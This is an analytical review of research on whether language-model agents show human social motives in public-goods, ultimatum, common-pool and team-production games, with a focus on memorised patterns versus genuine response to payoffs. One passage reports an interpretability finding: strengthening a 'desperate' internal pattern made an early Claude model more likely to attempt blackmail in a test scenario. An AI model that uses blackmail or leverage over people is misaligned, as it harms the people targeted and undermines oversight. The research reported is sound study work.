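# Do Language-Model Agents Show Human Social Motives in Group Games and Team Tasks?

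## The games, the human results and the agents that play them

Economists study cooperation by having people play short games for money, in which each player's earnings depend on what the others do. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by contributing less but all are better off if all contribute. Some players turn down money when the split looks unfair to them, and some spend their own earnings to punish a player who contributes too little, so people are not simply maximising their own earnings. Researchers attribute this behaviour to social motives, which are stable tendencies to give weight to other people's payoffs, conduct or expectations when choosing.

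In the last few years, researchers have run the same games with language models as the players. A language-model agent is a language model given a role, a record of past events and a set of permitted actions. A program carries out its replies as moves in a game or work on a task. An agent's "social motive" here means only how its choices vary with what others earn, do or expect, and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

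Researchers study these agents partly because they hope to use them in place of human subjects. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can generate simulated participants at a scale that would be hard to reach with people, and Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, calls this prospect "a laboratory without recruitment costs". The other reason is that agents are being used for group work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, describe teams of agents in science and software development that draw on shared computing time or credits. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) adds examples in which agents allocate budgets and negotiate over common resources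 on people's behalf. The two uses call for different agents, because one that slacks off the way people do would simulate human subjects accurately but work poorly in a team.

### Public goods: giving to a common pot

The public goods game is the usual test of free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others provide. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per period. Members could keep their tokens or put any number of them into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever had put it there. Player *i* therefore earns

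$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na$$

where *y* is the endowment (20), *g* a player's contribution, *a* the return per token to every player (0.4) and *n* the size of the group (4).

The condition on the right makes the game a dilemma. A player who gives a token gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four players give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. A lone free-rider among three full contributors keeps 20 and receives 24 from the project, for a total of 44, while each contributor earns 24.

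Two reference points recur in all this research, the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for nobody to give anything, because each player earns more by giving less, whatever the others do. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total earnings. Here that means everyone gives everything, and the group earns 128 tokens, compared with 80 when nobody gives. Many papers instead use the Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But an outcome with a lone free-rider is also Pareto optimal, since any change that helps the contributors lowers the free-rider's earnings, so total earnings are the safer measure.

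Repeating the game a known number of times should not lead selfish players to give. Nothing follows the last period, so they give nothing in it. Knowing that, they have no reason to give in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve public-goods experiments with human groups, in which average contributions in the first periods were between 40 and 60 per cent of the endowment. By the final period, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. The human benchmark includes this decline as well as the starting level, but the cause of the decline is disputed. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes two explanations. One is that conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more and less when others give less, grow disappointed in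 their groups, and the other is that players gradually learn what pays.

Costly punishment means paying from one's own earnings to reduce another player's. In Fehr and Gächter's second treatment, members saw one another's contributions after each period and could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. This option made a large difference among the 112 students, although it should make none among selfish players, who would never buy points.

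| Mean contribution out of 20 tokens (Fehr and Gächter) | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Final period, no punishment | Final period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of members gave all 20 tokens in the final period when punishment was possible. When it was not possible, 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing.

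Average contributions also depend on the details of the game. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups. Players in that analysis contributed an average of 37.7 per cent of their endowment, according to *Aging and wisdom*. Zelmer found higher contributions when the return per token was higher, when players could communicate, when groups stayed together and when the instructions framed the game positively. Contributions were lower when endowments were unequal, when players were experienced and when experimenters asked players beforehand what they expected of the others.

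A fair comparison with agents therefore has to match the design, including small details that are easy to miss. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes, as in the four-player game. But if all seven share one pool, a token returns about 0.23 to its giver, and a lone free-rider makes about 47, compared with 44 in the four-player game. The temptation to free-ride would then be stronger than in the human experiment.

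### Common pools: taking from a shared stock

In a common-pool game, players take from a shared resource instead of giving to one, and in more complex versions whatever they leave grows back. Suppose five people fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles before the next season, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after one season. If one person takes 20 while the others take 10, that person catches twice as much that season, but the remaining 40 tonnes grow back to only 80.

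The strength of the dilemma depends on how fast the resource regrows. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* presents a model in which fast enough regrowth removes the dilemma, because even self-interested players preserve the stock, while slower regrowth leads to depletion. In the accompanying laboratory tests, favourable growth was necessary but not sufficient for good management. A surviving stock is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the regrowth rate is known.

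Human groups generally overharvest renewable resources when no rule limits who may take or how much, and letting members talk to each other has repeatedly improved the outcome. Experiments differ so much in how large the resource is, how fast it regrows and how long the game lasts that this general pattern is a better benchmark than any single percentage.

Some agent studies leave out the regrowth. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use, ten players may each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and the experimenters triple whatever is left and split it equally. Everyone earns 10 if they all take 10, and 30 if nobody takes anything. If one player takes 10 and the others take nothing, that player earns 37 and the others earn 27 each. This is a public goods game in which players take from the pool instead of contributing to it. Kumar and colleagues' human benchmark is that people extract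 40 to 60 per cent of the socially optimal level, but that figure cannot apply to this version because the social optimum is to take nothing.

### The ultimatum game: offering and refusing

The ultimatum game has only two players. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Any agreement gives the pair the same total, so only a refusal wastes money.

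A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. But an even split can also be a Nash equilibrium, because if the proposer offers half and the responder would refuse anything less, neither gains by changing strategy. The selfish prediction also requires assuming that nobody carries out a threat that costs them money, but people regularly do.

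In the first ultimatum game experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent and a mean refusal rate of 16.2 per cent. Results varied widely between studies. The average offer was 26 per cent among 21 participants in a study in Peru and 51 per cent among 11 in a study in Japan. When there was more money to divide, responders refused less often and proposers offered a slightly smaller share. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20 per cent or less.

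Refusals are often attributed to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether one is behind or ahead. Generous offers are harder to interpret, because a purely selfish proposer who fears refusal will make them too. The average refusal rate can also mislead, because it depends on the offers that responders received. If a set of agents always offers half, its responders will have almost no reason to refuse, and a rate near zero does not show how they would treat an offer of 10 per cent.

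### Team production: sharing output, bearing effort

Teamwork has the same structure as a public good when members share the product but each must supply their own effort. Suppose four people split the value of a joint product equally. Each hour of work adds 8 euros to that value, and working *h* hours takes effort equivalent to a cost of *h*²/2 euros, so each further hour is more tiring than the last. The group does best if everyone works 8 hours. The product is then worth 256 euros, and each member receives 64, or 32 after subtracting the cost of effort. But a member receives only 2 of the 8 euros that an extra hour produces, so each does best individually by stopping after 2 hours. A member who does this while the others work 8 hours gains 50 euros after effort, but if all four stop after 2 hours, each gains only 14.

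The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if a team pays out its whole output to its members and can observe only the total, no sharing rule, equal or not, makes the efficient level of effort a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004) explains the argument in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's paper of the same name. A shortfall in output does not reveal who caused it, so to deter every possible shirker, the team would have to cut each member's pay by more than that member would save by shirking. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output, but a team that pays out everything it earns cannot cut total pay by more than its output has fallen. It can solve the problem only by being willing to withhold some of its output from everyone, for instance by paying every member a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short.

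Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, call the result "universal shirking" and apply it to teams of software agents, with computing resources as the private cost. The phrase overstates the theorem, which rules out only full effort; in the example above, everyone still works two hours. Applying the theorem to agents also assumes that each agent bears the cost of its own computation, which is true only if somebody has written that cost into its payoffs.

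Researchers who want to study teamwork with simple numbers often use the weakest-link game, in which the least effort in the group sets the result for all. In Kumar and colleagues' version ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own:

$$u_i = 2\min_j e_j - e_i$$

If all ten choose 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one chooses 3, that player earns 6 − 3 = 3 and the other nine earn 6 − 10 = −4.

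Free-riding lowers a player's own payoff in this game. When everyone else is at 10, a player who drops to 9 saves 1 in effort and loses 2 in output. A player also loses by raising effort above the others' level, so every outcome in which all choose the same number is a Nash equilibrium, from all at 0 to all at 10. Low effort in this game therefore suggests doubt about the others more than selfishness, and it should not count as social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a group than one would alone.

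People give in to that doubt quickly when the group is large. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from games with efforts from 1 to 7. By the fifth period, the lowest effort was 7 in 86 per cent of pairs but only 18 per cent of groups of three, and it was 1 in every group of eight or more. In Weber's own groups of twelve, the lowest effort never rose above 1 if they started at full size, but it did in several groups that began as a pair and added newcomers who knew the group's history. Kumar and colleagues quote a human mean effort of about 3 to 4. Their agents choose on a scale from 0 to 10, while the experiments in Weber's review used 1 to 7, so it is sounder to compare the decline in effort than its level.

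Their study also includes a harsher kind of team production, in which members' contributions are multiplied together, so a single zero makes the group's product zero. Two groups of five draw on one pool of 200 units. Each player withdraws from 0 to 10 units, which raises the quality of that player's work but also counts as a cost. Both groups must pass a threshold before anyone receives the reward of 20. By their formula, if all ten players withdraw 6, both groups just pass and everyone earns 14. If all withdraw 5, both fail and everyone loses 5. Until the product fails, a player who withdraws little could be either thrifty or free-riding.

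### How a language model takes part

In the simplest set-up, the model fills in a form every round. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tells the model that it is one agent in a repeated public goods game, that it can put 0 to 20 tokens into a pool, and that the pool grows fivefold before all agents share it equally. The model must reply with a whole number and a reason of at most twelve words, in a fixed format that a program can read. The program then works out the payoffs and starts the next round.

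Other studies run the game as a continuing conversation. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two players decide over five rounds how much of 100 dollars to put into a pot that grows by a factor of 1.3. Each reply mixes the model's reasoning with the amount it chooses, so the amount has to be extracted from the text. The next message reports the pot's new value. Bin Tareaf avoids the extraction step by accepting one structured action per call. The program stores any reason the model adds but never treats it as behaviour.

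In the form-like designs, the model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's only memory is the text the program puts into its prompt, and the experimenter decides how much to include. Bin Tareaf supplies a table of the last five rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give each agent its own decisions, reasoning and results from the last five rounds, along with the choices and payoffs of all the others. The other players' labels change every round, so an agent can see that someone gave nothing but cannot follow that player across rounds. Fehr and Gächter did much the same with their students by shuffling the order in which the other members' contributions appeared on the screen.

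Prompts differ in how much guidance they give. The one in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* includes a statement that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, and advice to consider how a choice affects later rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal or norm out of theirs. Fehr and Gächter also kept their instructions to students neutral, using "project" for the public good and "points" for punishment. High contributions under the first prompt may be partly due to its hint, and they can't be compared with the students' contributions without further tests.

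The stakes also differ. Fehr and Gächter's students earned 34 dollars on average, and Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical money from their analysis because they considered such choices different. An agent's tokens are numbers in a text and can't buy anything, so every agent experiment is hypothetical by the standard of the ultimatum literature.

One model usually plays all the parts, through separate calls, so that no copy sees another's reasoning. The copies come from the same source, so they don't bring different temperaments to the group as four students would. Their responses still vary, because a model picks its words partly at random, to a degree that the experimenter sets. A single game therefore proves little, so researchers repeat it to see the range of results and how often each occurs. Bin Tareaf ran each repeated game 30 times for nearly every model in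 its basic form, and Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations of five rounds each. Thirty runs of one model are closer to thirty observations of one subject than to a sample of thirty people. They show how consistent that model is, but claims about models in general require testing many models. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 with freely downloadable weights, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf tested twelve small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* covers five production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

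## Telling a social motive from a copied pattern of play

Suppose an agent in the ultimatum game rejects an offer of 20 points out of 100, as most people would. The weakest claim is that its choices match human averages. A stronger claim is that it has a social motive, meaning its choices change with circumstances as the motive predicts. An agent that refuses because the shares are unequal should refuse less often as the shares become more equal, and should take into account what it gives up by refusing. A third claim is that the agent feels something, such as resentment at a stingy offer.

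Experiments with games can test the first two claims but not the third, and looking inside a model does not settle the third either. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, and reports what changed when researchers strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made an early version of the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Such a pattern influences behaviour much as a motive would, but Anthropic cautions that the findings do not show whether the model feels anything.

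Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence of feeling. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level at which each theory locates it, from outward behaviour and computation to the organisation of a living body. They calculate a probability that current language models are conscious, which ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on which theories they favour and how they interpret the evidence. Another result from a public goods game would do little to narrow that range. They offer the figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.

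### More than a matching average

Matching the human average is weak evidence that a model has a social motive, because very different sets of choices can have the same average. If half of the proposers in a group offer 50 points and half offer 30, a model that always offers 40 matches their mean, even though none of them offered 40. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that human answers tend to form several peaks, which suggests several types of player, while a language model's answers usually form only one. Comparisons between models and people should therefore cover the whole distribution of choices and, in repeated games, the trend over rounds.

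*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compared the full distributions of models' and people's requests in the 11–20 game. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus another 20 if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request suggests how many steps ahead the player is thinking. People most often ask for 17. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models in early 2024. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, and no model's distribution matched the human one.

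An agent with a motive should also make the same choices when the wording changes but the rules do not. In the 11–20 game, GPT-4 thought fewer steps ahead when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English. But consistency is not useful evidence of a motive if the agent never changes its choices. Gao and colleagues tried two variants of the rules, one that shifts people's choices and one that hardly affects them. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played both exactly as they had played the original, so we can learn little from their consistency in the second. Gao and colleagues recommend checking that a model both changes its choices where people do and keeps them where people do.

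### Experiments the models already know

A model could pass all of these comparisons from memory. Language models learn from text that includes papers and textbooks about the classic experiments. A model that has learned from them that people refuse offers below about 30 per cent can refuse such offers without giving any weight to the other player's payoff. Even a distribution of choices that matches the human one can be copied. The only model Gao and colleagues tried that came statistically close to the human distribution in the 11–20 game was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on the published choices from the original experiment.

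In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai argued that a model's training data should contain nothing about the experiment it is simulating, because otherwise "the model may simply repeat the prior data". They admitted that this is hard to ensure with models that other people have trained. So they wrote new material for three of their four experiments, but not for the ultimatum game.

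To test how well models know particular games, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write out the instructions for the 11–20 game and for the beauty contest, in which players guess a number and the guess closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts and the 11–20 instructions almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest. The models played the less familiar 11–20 game poorly, which suggests that memory had helped them in the beauty contest, although the two games also differ in other ways.

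A model that recognises a game is not necessarily reciting it from training data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) criticised an experiment in which randomly paired agents earned points for choosing the same name, and whole populations settled on one. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and knew the best move after a success, and many predicted that the group would converge. They concluded that nobody can tell from the outcome whether such agents are forming a convention or acting out a result they know. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, answered that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out genuine group dynamics.

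Copying patterns may be enough for a model to predict people's choices well. Centaur is a model trained to predict what people chose in 160 psychology experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four of its tasks with an instruction to always answer J. If Centaur had followed that instruction, it would have predicted human choices badly, but it still predicted them better than purpose-built psychological models did on all four tasks. Centaur did better with the original instructions, so it made some use of them, but Liu and Ding think it relied heavily on regularities in the sequences of answers.

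Changing a famous game's payoffs so that the choices behind its usual result score badly is a more reliable test than giving the game a new story, because a model may still recognise the structure under the story. With the payoffs changed, a model that responds to its circumstances should make different choices, while one that is repeating its training data will keep producing the famous result even though it scores worse.

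### Twelve models in the SILICA study

In August 2026 Bin Tareaf applied all these tests in a study called SILICA. Across 9,115 runs, twelve models played a public goods game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, several one-shot bargaining games, the 11–20 game and a naming game like the one that Barrie and Törnberg criticised. About three hours before the first run, Bin Tareaf posted the margins within which a model's results would count as agreeing with people's. Public-goods contributions, for instance, had to be within 10 percentage points of the human figure, and ultimatum offers within 5. The whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference had to fall inside the margin, so a model could not pass merely because the data were too noisy to show a difference.

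The public goods game had the same payoffs as Fehr and Gächter's. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight made contributions equivalent to the human benchmark in round 1, but none did in round 10.

| Mean contribution, per cent of endowment (Bin Tareaf) | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50 | 15 |
| Conditional-cooperator program | 48 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 79 |
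| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 0 |

Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, and three gave exactly the same amount. Only Qwen3-32B gave less, and it had started far below the human level.

A short program with no language model did much better. It followed a rule of conditional cooperation based on how people behave in experiments, and its contributions fell much as people's do. A slight tendency to give less than others is enough to produce such a decline. If all four players start at 10 points and then give 80 per cent of the previous round's average, each gives 1.3 points by round 10. Bin Tareaf also ran a program that learned from its own earnings, and its contributions fell by only 3 percentage points. The contributions of a faster learner might have fallen further, so this result doesn't settle whether disappointment or learning explains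 the human decline.

The rising contributions are harder to interpret than the failure to match people. Four copies of a generous model seldom meet a free-rider, so their contributions could rise even if each copy would cut back on meeting one. But the results count against Teo's (2026) argument in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models answer well-known games by retrieving the textbook rational solution, and so do not depart from it in the ways people typically do. In this game the textbook solution is to give nothing, and Qwen3-32B was the only model that ended up doing so. Teo also proposes testing whether what happens in earlier rounds changes an agent's later choices, which would help to show whether these agents respond to one another.

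In SILICA, agents could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, and every point spent took 3 from the target. The option to punish raised contributions among Fehr and Gächter's students, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Agents punished others in 97 per cent of runs for the median model, which on its own would look like a human trait, but they lacked the human response to being punished, which is to contribute more.

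When punishment was available, contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on it (rank correlation −0.84). The two models that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, contributed the same with the option as without it. Causation could run either way, because agents may punish more when contributions are already falling. The comparison between games with and without the option is better evidence that the option lowered contributions.

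The test of wording gave mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds, but its rate fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, and Llama 3.1's fell by 40. Cooperation that depends this much on the order of the actions is weak evidence of a social motive.

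However, most changes of this sort had no detectable effect. Presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content of the prompt, for example by adding a self-interested persona or an instruction to reason step by step, shifted it in 56 of 111.

Newer models that reason before answering seem less sensitive to order when one action offers a larger prize. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six such models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in matching pennies, a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice. When both actions offered that player the same prize, every model chose whichever action came first in at least 96 per cent of replies. Foster put each action first in half of the prompts, so the overall split was close to the even one that game theory prescribes. When one action's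 prize was four times as large as before, the models chose it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, compared with 96 per cent of people in an earlier experiment. Game theory still prescribes an even split, so the models departed from it in the same way as people. Matching pennies involves no cooperation or fairness, though, and Foster's results do not show whether order would still sway these models in a social dilemma.

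In SILICA's naming game, giving every agent the same list order made a real process of reaching agreement look like a memorised result. Six models settled on a shared name as soon as the program could register agreement. In the five whose records Bin Tareaf had kept, the agents agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received the ten names in a different order, all the agents in a group still converged on the same name, but this took 75 to 129 interactions instead of the minimum of 50. The agents had a common preference among the names. A model's ability to name a game from its instructions also did not predict how it would play, so recognising a game is weaker evidence that the model is reciting what it has read about it.

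### When the famous result no longer pays

Bin Tareaf then altered the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, cooperating earned more than defecting, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, when the other player can no longer retaliate. In the altered game defecting only loses points, so the most natural explanation is that the model was copying this pattern from the ordinary game.

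In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A responder who applies the human threshold from the literature should refuse offers up to about 30 and accept the rest. The two rules differ only for offers between about 30 and 40.

In the first version of the test, the models made their own offers, and seven of the nine never made one in that range, so the test could not distinguish the two rules. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. The threshold in the table is the highest offer that a model generally refused.

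| Behaviour when refusing pays 40 (Bin Tareaf) | Models | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 10 to 37, accepts 40 and above | R1-Distill | Compares the offer with the 40 points |
| Refuses 10 to 30, accepts 33 and 37 | Qwen3-32B | May be applying the familiar human threshold |
| Threshold rises, from 25 to 33 or from 33 to 40 | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | Responds to the new payoff, at least roughly |
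| Threshold falls, from 33 to 10 or from 50 to 45 | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B | Reacts to the change, but in the wrong direction |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 | No consistent comparison of offers |

Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as having the threshold for accepting offers that maximizes its payoff. It was also the only model in the study with special training in reasoning. The count is slightly unfair to Qwen2.5-7B, because a player loses nothing by refusing an offer of 40, but R1-Distill was also unusually consistent, making the more profitable choice in 98 per cent of games, compared with a median of 61 per cent across the models.

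Bin Tareaf regards Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised threshold. The model gave up 3 points by accepting 37 and 7 by accepting 33, while refusing the offers that people are known to refuse. But it had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memory of the human result should have been easiest to apply, and this does not fit Bin Tareaf's explanation well. The altered payoff may have prompted the model to recall the human figure, or the model may have weighed the 40 points badly. We cannot tell which from its answers alone.

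An average refusal rate can also mislead when a model has no threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even taking 10 points when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing always loses points. In the altered game, an agent that refuses everything makes the more profitable choice for every offer below 40, so it appears to follow the payoffs even though it isn't responding to them.

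Passing this test is evidence that an agent is not reciting, but does not show that it cares about fairness. When R1-Distill was offered exactly 40, it would receive 40 whether it accepted or refused, but accepting would leave the proposer with 60. A responder who resented being behind would refuse in order to deny the proposer the larger share. R1-Distill accepted, as a responder with no interest in the proposer's payoff might do. To show a social motive, an agent would have to take its own payoff into account and still depart from the most profitable choice in the direction that the motive predicts.

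### How far the results reach

The SILICA models were all small, and four ran in a compressed form that stores their numbers less precisely. Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, was trained to imitate a larger model and completed only part of the programme. SILICA therefore gives no direct evidence about the leading models of 2026, and its most striking result about reasoning comes from a single model.

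Within the Qwen3 family, choices in the 11–20 game came steadily closer to the human distribution as model size increased, and Qwen3-32B came closest of all twelve models. But Qwen3-32B gave far less than people did in the public goods game. Its close match in the 11–20 game could reflect better reasoning or better recall of published data, since Gao and colleagues had warned that their results would change once models learned that data.

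*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check a simulation more thoroughly when they want to draw stronger conclusions from it. Bin Tareaf graded results on a similar scale and found none strong enough to carry over to people. Only the formation of conventions received the middle grade, which is for findings that survive changes to the set-up. All other results were graded as exploratory.

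One could object that people's motives are learned too. Barrie and Törnberg point to research in which economics students reached the outcomes that theory predicts more often than others did. They call this a human form of data leakage. People's choices also depend on context. Ultimatum offers vary between countries, contributions to public goods vary with the instructions, and even the labels and positions of the options can sway people.

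But where a motive came from does not affect whether an agent has it in the sense tested here. Someone who learned in childhood to refuse unfair offers can still notice that refusing now earns 40 points. The problem with Qwen3-8B's behaviour is that it took 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

The objection applies more strongly to the standard of comparison. If people's choices also shift when the order of the options changes, it is fairer to compare agents with people facing the same changes than to require that agents' choices never shift. Gao and colleagues had human results for their two variants of the 11–20 game. SILICA has no human results for its altered ultimatum game and compares the models only with the most profitable choice. Some people would probably refuse 45 points out of resentment, so they would fail by that standard too.

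## Fairness in ultimatum bargaining

Economists usually treat fairness in bargaining as inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, expressed it as a formula with two weights. If player *i* earns $x_i$ and the other player earns $x_j$, the outcome is worth

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

to player *i*. The weight α is the cost of each point by which player *i* is behind, and β is the cost of each point by which player *i* is ahead. Both are zero for a player who cares only about money. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They showed that if some people care about equity in this way, the same formula can explain why people punish free-riders at their own expense and why they still bargain hard in competitive markets.

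### What the two weights predict

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share *s* of the pot, where *s* is less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − *s*, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2*s*. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth zero, so the responder accepts if

$$s - \alpha(1 - 2s) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. At these values of α, the responder accepts no less than about 27 per cent (α = 0.6) to 33 per cent (α = 1) of the total. With α = 0.6, an offer of 20 points out of 100 is worth 20 − 0.6 × 60 = −16, so the responder refuses it. An offer of 30 is worth 30 − 0.6 × 40 = 6, so the responder accepts it. The threshold stays below one half however large α is, so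 inequity aversion cannot explain the refusal of an even split.

When a proposer is ahead, giving the responder one more point lowers the proposer's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two. This is worthwhile only if β is greater than one half. A proposer with a smaller β offers just enough to be accepted, and would give nothing if the responder could not refuse. A proposer with a larger β offers half whether or not the responder can refuse. Real people often give something between nothing and half, and *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) notes that the restriction to those two amounts comes from assuming that people value money linearly.

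Fear of refusal alone can also lead to an even split. Suppose a proposer with β = 0 believes that a responder will certainly accept 50 points out of 100, has an 80 per cent chance of accepting 40, and a 50 per cent chance of accepting 30. The proposer expects to earn 50 from the first offer, 48 from the second and 35 from the third, so offering half is most profitable.

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple learning program as the proposer and rewarded it only for the money it kept, so it had no preference for equality. Its opponents were trained on answers from GPT-4. The proposer learned to keep 8 dollars out of 10 when GPT-4 had answered as "a human called Jerry", but settled near an even split when GPT-4 had answered as a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness.

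### An early match with human responders

In one of the first ultimatum experiments on language models, Aher and colleagues (2022) tested five OpenAI models as responders. Each prompt described two named people dividing $10 and ended just before the responder's decision. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "accept" and "reject" across 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

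The largest model, text-davinci-002, almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, much as people do. In smaller models, the size of the offer made little difference to acceptance rates. The large model's answers also depended on the players' names. When the offer was 2 dollars, the model had men accept it from women 60 per cent of the time on average, and women accept it from men 20 per cent of the time. Those rates imply different values of α for the same model.

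### One pair of weights for both roles?

If a model has a stable aversion to inequality, the same α (aversion to being behind) and β (aversion to being ahead) should describe it as proposer and as responder. Corazzini and colleagues estimated both weights for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, using pots of 2 to 10 units and repeating each set-up 100 times. They obtained α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 0.54, so the estimated aversion to being ahead is the stronger of the two, whereas in humans it is usually the weaker.

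The estimates of α and β are both doubtful. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with α = 0.45 would refuse anything below about 24 per cent of the pot. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. The small pots may have inflated the estimate of α, because the smallest positive offer from a pot of 4 is a quarter of it. Corazzini and colleagues calculated β from average ultimatum offers, so their estimate also reflects any fear of refusal.

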